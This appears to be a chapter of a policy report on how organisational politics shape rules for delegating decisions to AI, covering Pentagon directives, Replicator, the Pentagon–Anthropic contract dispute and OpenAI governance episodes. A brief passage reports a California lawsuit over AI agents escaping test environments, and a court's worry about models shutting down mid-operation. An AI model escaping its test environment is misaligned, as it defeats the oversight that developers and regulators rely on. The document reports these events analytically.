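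Each organisation makes exceptions for what it fears most. The Pentagon can waive its senior reviews when soldiers urgently need a weapon, and OpenAI can change its safeguards when a competitor gets ahead. Google's framework includes a related idea in its ordinary test for release, which treats the additional risk from releasing a model as probably low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. A rival's release is harder to invent than a military emergency because outsiders can see it. The danger is that several labs could relax their safeguards at once, each citing the others as the reason.

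The labs also revise their rules much faster than the Pentagon, which took more than ten years to replace its 2012 directive. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. Frequent revision suits a technology that changes every few months, and each of Anthropic's updates since version 3.0 was fairly small. But an employee can hardly build a routine around a rule that may change next month, and someone who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause had no say when the company dropped it.

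SB 53 does little to slow this down, since it requires a large developer to follow its own framework but lets the developer revise most of the contents. A court could impose firmer requirements, which the developer could appeal against but not rewrite. EconoTimes reported on 18 November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and was seeking a court order requiring safeguards.

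## Bureaucratic politics and control of the rules

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a public contest over who sets the limits on an AI system. Most such contests happen inside an organisation, among offices that share its general aims but disagree about who should have to ask whom for permission. Political scientists call this bureaucratic politics, meaning bargaining among units that have different interests, budgets and missions. Applied to delegation rules, the argument runs as follows:

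1. Units want autonomy, budgets and certainty.
2. A delegation rule redistributes all three.
3. So units bargain over its wording, its interpretation and its exceptions.

If the argument is sound, a rule is a compromise among offices, and the balance of power among them can shift after the rule is signed, even if its wording stays the same.

### What a rule gives and takes away

The best-known model of such bargaining comes from Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison compared three explanations of what governments do. In the first, a government acts like a single person choosing the best means to an end. In the second, its organisations follow their standard procedures. In the third, officials bargain, each seeing the problem from their own post, and the outcome may be one that none of them would have chosen.

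One episode in the book is directly about delegation. President Kennedy had ordered a naval blockade of Cuba, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked Admiral George Anderson how the Navy would stop the first Soviet ship. Anderson replied that the Navy's manual covered it. McNamara insisted that nobody fire without his permission. Both men accepted the blockade but disagreed about how much of it the president had delegated to the Navy. The story rests on participants' memories, and retelling has probably made it more dramatic.

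The first premise has decent support. According to Fay, Posen thinks armed forces adopt doctrine to reduce uncertainty. In his view, they face more of it than most agencies because civilians may interfere with them, their members have mixed motives, and they seldom get to practise their main task realistically. Fay also writes that when the Cold War ended, General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed making the American force 25 per cent smaller while keeping its structure and doctrine. Military leaders resisted at first, then accepted the cut to avoid more fundamental changes, and stayed united against civilian reformers for over a decade.

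So the services gave up size, and the money that goes with it, to keep control of how they were organised. This makes the premise more believable but the theory less useful for prediction. An analyst who knows that a unit wants three things can explain almost any choice afterwards by deciding which mattered most.

The second premise holds for some rules more than others. For the imagined Army drone that hunts radars, senior review under Directive 3000.09 gives three officials outside the Army a say over the Army's weapon, and the required tests use up the programme's money. The Army also cannot be sure when or whether approval will come. The testing office gains work and influence. By contrast, the Pentagon's instruction on AI-written software mostly extends existing code review, so it would probably cause less fighting.

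Bargaining may not follow if someone can impose an answer. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose the officials who do the bargaining and decide which of them to listen to. He argued that Allison's model attributes a president's preferences to the bureaucracy and gives leaders an excuse when things go wrong. His objection is strongest on matters a leader cares about and follows closely, but few presidents or defense secretaries have time to follow whether a particular drone counts as semi-autonomous.

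Loose wording alone is weak evidence of bargaining. Every service could accept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", as one would expect of a compromise, but American officials also had a good practical reason to leave it undefined. A record of which offices asked for which exceptions would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see one.

### Alarmed civilians and rival services

Posen's 1984 book explains how such settlements break down. Armed forces left to themselves keep the doctrine that protects their autonomy and reduces uncertainty. Major change comes when a foreign threat alarms political leaders and they intervene, usually with help from mavericks inside the service. In Posen's British case, the Royal Air Force preferred bombers in the 1930s, but ministers who were worried about Germany and the cost of bombers pushed it towards fighters and air defence in time for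 the Battle of Britain. In France, civilians largely left doctrine to the generals, and the army kept its slow, centrally controlled "methodical battle".

Later scholars disputed both cases. Stephen Rosen argued that British officers had worked on air defence for years before ministers took an interest. Elizabeth Kier pointed out that French civilians did intervene, by cutting conscription to one year, and that the army then concluded that short-service conscripts could only defend. Civilian action mattered in her account too, but the army's beliefs led it to adopt a doctrine that the civilians had not chosen.

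Another school thinks rivalry between military services is the main explanation. Its standard case is Polaris, the missile that American submarines began carrying on patrol in 1960. Harvey Sapolsky's *The Polaris System Development* (1972) describes how the Navy saw the Air Force take most of the nuclear mission, along with its money and prestige. The Navy set up a Special Projects Office in 1955 and had a working system in about five years. Sapolsky attributes much of this speed to the office's political skill. It presented Polaris as unlike any rival missile, won over possible critics, and advertised a planning method called PERT, which tracked thousands of tasks on charts. Sapolsky found that PERT did little to manage the work but persuaded Congress and senior officials that the office was superbly run, so they left the office alone. In Meyer and Rowan's terms, this use of PERT was ceremony,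 although it protected an office that was getting results.

Each school explains part of the Polaris case. Civilian advisers alarmed by Soviet missiles had recommended a sea-based weapon in 1955, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 loosened budgets for everyone. Rivalry better explains why the Navy was so eager once it had the chance. In Fay's account of the 1990s, doctrine stagnated while the services were united, which fits the rivalry explanation. He advises officials to give military leaders fewer chances to unite.

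Both theories need to be applied carefully to rules that restrain delegation. Military services compete by offering to do more, so rivalry between them would tend to produce autonomous weapons faster than limits on them. Civilians alarmed by a foreign enemy would push for the same result. They would probably tighten a delegation rule only if something other than the enemy's strength alarmed them, such as an accident or the prospect of domestic surveillance.

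### Replicator

In 2023 the Biden administration announced the Replicator Initiative, which aimed to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous air, sea and land systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small flying munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, according to Steckler, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000.

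Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, gave Replicator no budget line. It drew on money the services already had, which she presented as a way to move quickly without "new bureaucracy". Because the money came through the services, they could require the team to use their existing types of contract. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles like these largely determined the result. Some of the officers making the purchases may have lacked the technical knowledge to judge what they were buying. One acquisition office then managed the Switchblade as an aircraft while another managed it as a munition.

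Hicks had some reason to avoid asking Congress for separate funds. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, once asked a House subcommittee for money to experiment with, and the subcommittee demanded a line-by-line account of his request. He told Steckler he left feeling he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes".

The drones came without new doctrine or organisation, so units had no guidance on how to use them. Initial testing was also too limited to prepare the Switchblade for the heavy jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly.

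The case fits the bureaucratic argument well. A civilian leader worried about a foreign rival intervened, as Posen would expect, but left the services in control of the money, the choice of weapon and the contracts. The services relied on procedures and a type of product they already knew. They showed little of the rivalry that drove Polaris, because they chose together and none of them risked losing a mission to another if it failed.

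Industry is the main competing explanation, and Steckler blames it too. The United States restricts Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told him that building drones in the country is "literally 100 times more expensive". The two officials also had an obvious interest in blaming somebody else. But another purchase, of an attack drone called LUCAS, suggests that industry could have done more. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat within a year. The purchase shows that a different contract could produce a usable drone quickly, but not that it could have produced thousands, because it isn't clear how many the company can make.

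The Pentagon has since merged many acquisition offices, and its planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put one organisation in charge of drones. That should help with split responsibilities like the Switchblade's, but it may not be enough. A single joint office has run the F-35 fighter programme since 2001, and the programme has still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

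### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 uses policy tools that Replicator lacked. In this memorandum, the Department of War (2026) tells its technology officials to base future funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects missions. Military exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a budget review. An office that refuses a data request from the department's chief digital and AI officer must justify the refusal within seven days. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

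The strategy describes military AI as a race and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is the kind of civilian intervention Posen described, and it encourages more delegation. The Barrier Removal Board's power could, as written, extend to Directive 3000.09, because the directive is department policy. But the strategy doesn't mention the directive or explain how the two waiver procedures would work together.

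Rewarding usage also discourages units from resisting, because a commander who leaves an AI system switched off because they do not yet trust it now risks the unit's budget. Judged by usage, the Army's pairing of Apaches with Shadow drones would have looked like a success.

An office can lose a contest over the rules without being abolished. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts were filled in February 2026, according to a notice in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

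### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The strategy also required officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days. This put the department in open conflict with a supplier that had written its own delegation rule.

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The contract terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. While the prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement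 worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers whose products could let someone sabotage military systems. Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

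The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under two laws.

The Pentagon's and Anthropic's stated positions on the weapons were close. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no wish to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). They disagreed over who could change the limits later. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would leave the department bound only by statutes, which do not ban autonomous weapons, and by its own directive, which it can rewrite. If the contract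 included Anthropic's terms, the department would also need the company's consent to change the limits.

### The reasons on each side

The government's main reason concerned who had authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's usage policy. Hegseth also told Anthropic that no other vendor had ever raised the same concerns.

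The department also feared failure in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He cited a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, the company's leaders expected the military to phone them for permission to cross a red line. Anthropic had offered this as a way to make exceptions. To a commander it would have looked like having to get a company executive's approval, and no army would want to depend on that in combat. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the department before the designation that his company had no objection to that use.

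Anthropic justified its refusal by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans. Amodei presented the restrictions as based on knowledge of how the models fail, and accepted that military decisions belong to the government. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also showed that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

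Both sides had a serious case about who should set limits. A supplier often knows best where its product is unreliable; a helicopter maker, for example, publishes a maximum load. But a ban on mass surveillance is partly a political judgement, and a company has no special standing to make it for a government. The ban on autonomous warfare depends both on Claude's error rate, which is a technical question, and on how much error a country should accept in war, which is a political one.

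The courts have disagreed about whether the government could punish the refusal. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the department may choose any AI vendor, but found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. The government's conduct did not suggest that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply the military, and on 4 March, after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract draft, saying "we are very close here".

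On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The law Lin applied concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. The appeals court read the other law more broadly, as covering any person who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as answering that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot use models "trapped in amber". The majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

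The majority's point about new versions is its best, because a company that cannot change an installed model can still influence its replacement. The department tests each version before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. However, every supplier poses this risk. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other such models. According to the appeals majority, the department singled out Anthropic because it had refused a contract term. According to Lin, the reason was that Anthropic had criticised the government in public.

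Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, AI companies will hesitate to write delegation rules into military contracts, and the limits will depend on Congress and the Pentagon.

### The other labs' contracts and the state of the case

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor at a difficult time for his own company, so his judgement needs independent support. Steckler writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded, and that both then faced criticism and resignations. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting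 Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Rivalry among suppliers worked here as rivalry among services did in Sapolsky's account. Hegseth could dismiss one company's limits because others were willing to sell, and a supplier's restriction is weak when the buyer can go elsewhere. Replacing the company still had a drawback. A government intelligence official quoted by Steckler said that adding Claude to the military's Maven targeting software had raised its output from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. This helps to explain why the department kept negotiating after announcing the ban.

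Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. For now, the designation the appeals court upheld keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Lin's ruling set aside the other designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

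### Bargaining inside an AI lab

Labs also have units with different interests. The table gives predictions, based on the bureaucratic argument, of what would happen if a lab proposed a rule on which decisions its internal agents may make. They are not findings about any company.

| Part of the lab | What it would want | What it would bargain for |
|---|---|---|
| Product teams | Release dates they can rely on | Short reviews, and exemptions for small updates |
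| Research teams | Early access to the newest model and plenty of computing power | A narrow definition of "deployment" that leaves out experiments |
| Security team | Few permissions for agents, and authority to stop them | A broad definition of an incident |
| Safety team | Time to test, and power to delay | Reviews that start automatically at a set threshold |
| Chief executive | Freedom to decide late, with competitors in view | Advisory wording and a right to override |
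| Board | Warning before a decision | A duty to report exceptions |

People will not fit these categories neatly. Many researchers worry about safety, for example. Employees who own shares also all gain when the company's value rises, whereas a naval officer gains nothing when the Air Force gets a new bomber. This common interest should soften disputes between teams, but it also gives nearly everyone at a lab a reason to dislike delay.

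### The right to override and two broken arrangements at OpenAI

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, explicitly allowed the company's leaders to decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so that the group could not "filibuster". The leaders can still reject the group's advice.

This is defensible because somebody has to answer for the decision, and a chief executive who could blame a committee would be less accountable. Clare makes the same case for giving one named official authority over a weapons project. A group with a veto might also face pressure over its membership until only people who never used the veto were left.

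Advisers who expect leaders to override them may soften their advice in advance, and then the records will show no overrides. Much depends on how difficult it is to override advice. The board's oversight committee could require leaders to give the board written reasons before deploying a model against advice, so that they would have to defend the choice while the directors could still stop it. Publishing the number of overrides each year would let outsiders see whether they were exceptional or routine, though it would not reveal softened advice.

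A unit can avoid a review body altogether, as Microsoft did in an early case. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early, unreleased version of GPT-4, without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

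The joint board could refuse only what someone submitted to it. Microsoft controlled the search engine and could start a test on its own. Public accounts don't establish whether its team deliberately evaded the rule or thought that a small trial was not a release. Either way, a software lock on unapproved models would have forced the team to ask for approval.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would study how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind"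 and struggling for computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

The pledge was easy to put off because it set no yearly minimum, and the company could have argued that most of the four years remained. ChatGPT had also become hugely popular, and paying customers could not use any processor that Superalignment was using. As with Replicator, a leader announced an ambitious goal without setting aside the resources for it, and the team had to ask for ones that others already wanted. The pledge would have had a better chance of being kept with a protected monthly allocation that other teams could not borrow from without the board's consent.

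### Whether labs are too small and too hierarchical

Bureaucratic politics may be the wrong name for this. OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees in late 2023. Its teams had no budgets from Congress or missions set by statute, and the chief executive could quickly merge or abolish them. Krasner would have said that OpenAI's leaders preferred to use the computing power elsewhere, not that the Superalignment team lost a bargain with the product teams.

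The objection may well be right about that episode, since the available accounts do not show who decided or how. It is weaker for the events of November 2023. OpenAI's board, at the top of the formal hierarchy, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on the 17th. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal authority, but the employees and Microsoft could withdraw the staff and money without which the company was worth very little.

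Google's history supports the same conclusion. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against the company's part in Maven, and Google soon announced it would not renew the contract. It kept a ban on AI for weapons until 2025.

These cases show that people can bargain even in a smaller organisation if they control something it cannot easily replace. But the bargainers were mostly individuals and investors, and they were strongest in a crisis, when many of them acted together. The officials Allison describes bargain every week, from permanent offices. A lab's safety team has no comparable protection, so a delegation rule there probably depends more on the chief executive's continued support than a Pentagon directive depends on any one secretary's.

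A lab could use its own records to find out how much bargaining matters. If the hierarchy settles everything, teams are likely to follow a rule about equally well once the chief executive has endorsed it. If teams bargain, those with the most valuable products are likely to have more and longer exemptions, and faster approvals, for similar risks.

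## Mavericks, senior sponsors and careers

A delegation rule that depends on one leader's support is at risk when that leader leaves. Scholars of military innovation disagree about whose support makes a change last. Barry Posen emphasised politicians and the unconventional officers they protect, while Stephen Rosen emphasised respected senior officers who influence promotion. Later researchers added the roles of soldiers in the field and debate within the profession.

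### Posen's mavericks and Fighter Command

Politicians who fear a foreign threat can order a military service to change, but they seldom know enough about aircraft or tanks to specify what it should do. Most officers who do know enough prefer the existing doctrine. In Posen's theory, a maverick officer provides the expertise the politicians lack, and they provide money and protection from hostile superiors.

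Posen's British example is Air Marshal Hugh Dowding. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who pressed the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1937 to buy more fighters, was a lawyer with no background in air warfare. Dowding, by contrast, had overseen the RAF's research since 1930 and backed the first radar experiments before taking over the new Fighter Command in 1936. There he built a system that ministers could fund but lacked the expertise to design. It connected radar stations and ground observers by telephone to operations rooms, where controllers tracked incoming raids and directed fighters to them by radio.

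Dowding was largely an insider. The RAF passed him over for its top post, but he had sat for years on the Air Council, its governing body. He lost his command in November 1940, just after the Battle of Britain, partly because of a dispute over tactics. His successor, Sholto Douglas, had sided with Dowding's critics but kept the control system. By then it consisted of buildings, cables and thousands of trained people, and it could continue without a senior supporter.

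Posen's theory is better at explaining how change starts than how it lasts. It implies that once the maverick leaves, the change is safe only while politicians remain alarmed and can find another expert. Fighter Command is a poor test of this, because Britain was at war and its politicians were still alarmed when Dowding left.

### Rosen's promotion pathways

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen objected that mavericks make poor reformers. Colleagues distrust an officer who goes to politicians to get his way, and without standing among them he has little influence over whom the service promotes. Rosen concluded that lasting change in peacetime comes from senior officers who have already succeeded in the traditional way. They use their standing to create a promotion pathway, which lets people who practise the new way of working reach senior posts.

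American aviation between the world wars offers an example of each type. Brigadier General Billy Mitchell campaigned in public for air power and accused his superiors of negligence, and the Army court-martialled him in 1925. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who had commanded a battleship, worked inside the Navy as head of its Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933. In 1926 Congress passed a law reserving the command of aircraft carriers for aviators, which gave young pilots a route to high rank and ambitious older officers a reason to learn to fly. One of those older officers, Ernest King, succeeded Moffett at the bureau and led the Navy during the Second World War. Politicians therefore mattered here too, but carrier aviation did not need their constant attention after the law passed.

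Rosen's theory therefore predicts that a change will survive its champion once officers who rose through the new pathway are choosing the next generation. Until then, a successor can close the pathway, and this period is long because an officer usually needs more than twenty years to become a general or an admiral.

One way to protect an innovation is to keep its champion in post. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, notes that senior commands normally last two to four years. A leader who spends the first year of a two-year command learning the job and the last six months as a lame duck has only six months of real influence. Sweeney, an Air Force officer, wants a general to run the service's adoption of AI for six to ten years. He cites a study by Andrew Krepinevich of four successful innovations, whose leaders, including Moffett, served six to twelve years. But a study of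 successes can't show that long tenure causes them. A leader with bad ideas could also stay for ten years, and services may keep leaders on because their projects are already going well.

Sweeney's most extreme example, Admiral Hyman Rickover, ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for 33 years. He fits both theories. Navy boards twice declined to make him a rear admiral, and he got the rank in 1953 only because senators intervened. He then personally interviewed the officers who wanted to serve on nuclear-powered ships, and those he chose came to dominate the submarine force. When he left in 1982, a presidential order gave his successors an eight-year term, which Congress later made law. The programme's strict reactor safety rules, which he was famous for enforcing himself, outlasted him.

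### Innovation from field units

Grissom's 2006 review also collected cases of innovation that began with units in combat. During the Spanish Civil War, German crews turned their 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns on tanks, without needing a politician or senior sponsor to think of the idea. An army review in 1937 dismissed the gun for this purpose, but it became one of the best-known anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

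Another of Grissom's cases shows how easily such a practice can fade. In Normandy in 1944, General Elwood Quesada's airmen put pilots with aircraft radios in the leading American tanks, so that a column could call in fighter-bombers directly. After the war, generals who had made their careers in bombers dominated the new US Air Force. In 1948 it downgraded Quesada's command, which was responsible for supporting ground troops, and he soon retired. American forces had to relearn much of this work in Korea. Similarly, the Army later copied Task Force ODIN's pairing of drones and helicopters in Iraq, but not the experimentation that had made it work.

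Small Wars Journal's *The Innovation Imperative* (2025) uses such failures to argue that armies should not rely on innovation from below. Ukrainian units adapt their drones very quickly, helped by the engineering skills that many soldiers, whose average age is about 40, bring from civilian jobs. But the army does not standardise what they learn, so one unit may keep using methods that another has abandoned. The article concludes that only senior leaders can turn a local practice into a general one. That seems right, but a senior leader who does not hear from the field may spread the wrong practice, as the US Army did with its Shadow drones.

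Field innovation can also weaken a delegation rule. A unit might find a better way to check an AI system's targets, or it might find that skipping the check saves a minute. If soldiers pass either habit on informally, headquarters may not learn of it until something goes wrong.

### The Australian Army's debate about AI

*Evolving towards military innovation* describes change as more gradual, growing out of years of professional debate. The officers interviewed disagreed about how far to use AI in command. One said commanders are uncomfortable with decisions that are not theirs, and "even less comfortable if decisions are vested in machines". Others thought AI could make subordinate units more capable, which would give commanders the confidence to delegate more to them.

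Both groups drew on the army's frustrating attempts to digitise its headquarters. One officer described a major exercise in 2017 in which the commander insisted on using a new digital command system that his staff could not get to work properly. They used it to brief him and did the real planning without it. This decoupling happened because a senior sponsor pushed a change before the staff were ready. Rosen's theory depends on such sponsors, but the exercise suggests that their enthusiasm can also lead staff to merely appear to comply.

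A change that rests on professional agreement should be the least affected by one person's departure, because many officers already understand and accept the reasons for it. The study cannot confirm this, because it recorded only opinions, and the researchers chose people involved in innovation, who may be more open to change than their colleagues. Debate also does not necessarily favour restraint, since officers could just as well agree that a required approval is a waste of time.

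### Careers in military AI

If Rosen is right, promotion results should show whether an armed force is serious about AI. The US Army's Artificial Intelligence Scholars programme, launched in 2019, sends about twenty young officers a year to a leading university for two years and then to the Army's AI centre for two more. Captain Nathaniel Fairbank, a graduate, writes for West Point's Modern War Institute that the Army recently considered seven scholars for promotion to major and chose four. Normally, more than 80 per cent of captains make major on time.

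Seven people are too few to prove much. If each had an 80 per cent chance of success, four or fewer would succeed about 15 per cent of the time by luck. Fairbank's account of the timetable is stronger evidence. A promotion board considers captains about four and a half years after they reach that rank. The programme takes four years, a compulsory military course takes another six months, and the command or staff job that boards expect takes at least a year. That adds up to at least five and a half years, so a scholar who follows the rules exactly can't finish all three before the board considers them.

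The annual evaluations make this worse. Superiors may give the top rating to no more than half the officers they assess, and because all the scholars go to the same centre, they compete with one another for it. For some, these are the only evaluations they have as captains. The Army disadvantaged AI specialists unintentionally, by adding a new career to rules written for an old one. In addition, when the officer responsible for helping scholars manage their careers left, the post stayed vacant for a year.

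The logistics branch has handled this better. Under Lieutenant General Michelle Donahue, it rewrote its career model so that data engineering and analysis jobs count towards promotion, and two scholars from other branches transferred to it. This is Rosen's mechanism on a small scale, since a senior officer with authority over careers made it safe for ambitious people to take up the new work. It is not yet clear whether the change will last under her successors.

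Drone operators have had similar trouble. Bradley Hoagland, an Air Force colonel then at the Brookings Institution, reported in 2013 that drone pilots had been promoted to major at a rate 13 per cent lower than other officers over the previous five years. Heavy workloads had left them less time for the courses that promotion boards reward. The same year, the Pentagon created a medal for drone and cyber operators that ranked above the Bronze Star. After protests from veterans and members of Congress, it cancelled the medal within about two months. In the Army, the general in charge of aviation training gave officers little reason to choose drones over helicopters. Steckler quotes the general, who resisted buying more drones in 2016 because "you start taking away from manned platforms".

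The Army has since created new specialties. Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025) describes one for officers and another for robotics warrant officers, technical experts who will serve in tactical units. The U.S. Army's *Army launches ‘adaptive promotion model’ pilot for officers* describes a trial that could lead to more flexible promotion in software, AI and robotics. According to Fairbank, the trial begins with doctors and dentists and lets boards consider officers from several year groups together, which would ease the scholars' timetable. He welcomes the new officer specialty but warns against moving every AI expert into it, because infantry officers built the best tools for infantry.

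A specialty gives people a job title and a first few promotions. Whether any of them become generals matters more for Rosen's purposes, but that will not be known for many years. The Pentagon also changed the route to that rank in September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* that colonels and Navy captains must now undergo a Joint Warfighter Evaluation. If the evaluation tests judgement about when to rely on AI, it could do more for delegation rules than any new specialty.

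### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is an upgrade of an earlier plan, which DefenseScoop described, for a smaller command under an existing one. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth's speech called for "institutional knowledge and career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters". This is consistent with Rosen's theory, but in that theory it also matters who controls those careers.

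| Power | What the Pentagon has planned | Who holds it for now |
|---|---|---|
| Careers and promotion | New specialties within each military department | The services |
| Start-up money | Funds from a bill that Congress may not pass | Congress |
| Buying equipment | Acquisition powers, to be discussed with Congress | Mainly the services |
| Doctrine | A broad mission to lead the department in autonomous warfare | Mainly the services |

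The services have the most control over promotion. Under federal law, the secretaries of the military departments convene the boards that select officers, and the new specialties will belong to those departments. A drone officer could do excellent work for the new command and then be considered for promotion by a board of pilots, tank commanders and ship captains.

The services are also setting up their own parts of the new organisation (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army acted a day after the announcement. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a memo that orders a new command and puts one office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems. The Army is converting an existing command to form the new one (Myers, 2026, *Army converts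 Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*). Converting a headquarters is quick and keeps experienced staff together. It also lets the Army keep control of its people and purchases while appearing to hand responsibility for autonomy to someone else.

The new command's start-up funding is also uncertain. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the money depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, and that the bill's passage is in doubt.

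An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, sets three early deadlines. By 4 December, the team building the command was to send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics. By 31 December, it must discuss the proposed powers with Congress, and by 7 January the Pentagon must send President Trump its choice of commander. As of 5 December, there was no known report that the team had met the first deadline. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. That would get the command started, but a later secretary could revoke those authorities by signing an order.

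The team's leaders look more like Posen's mavericks than Rosen's sponsors. Owen West is a Marine veteran and former energy trader, and Max Strasiser is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems. Both report directly to Hegseth. They may know far more about drones than most generals, but neither has a say in who is promoted to general. The choice of commander will therefore matter a good deal. A respected officer from a traditional branch could reassure the services, while a known critic of them would depend on Hegseth's protection, and the command is due to begin work less than sixteen months before the next presidential term.

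US Special Operations Command is the closest precedent. Congress created it in the 1980s because it thought the services neglected special operations. According to MITRE (2025), the command has had the power to buy its own equipment since 1987, spends about $2 billion a year on it and employs about 500 acquisition staff. The services kept their promotion boards, and the law lets the command's leader only monitor how special operations officers fare. But in 1987 the Army made Special Forces a separate branch, so officers could spend their whole careers there. In 2003 Peter Schoomaker, a former head of Special Operations Command, became the Army's chief of staff, but only because Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, a civilian, called him out of retirement.

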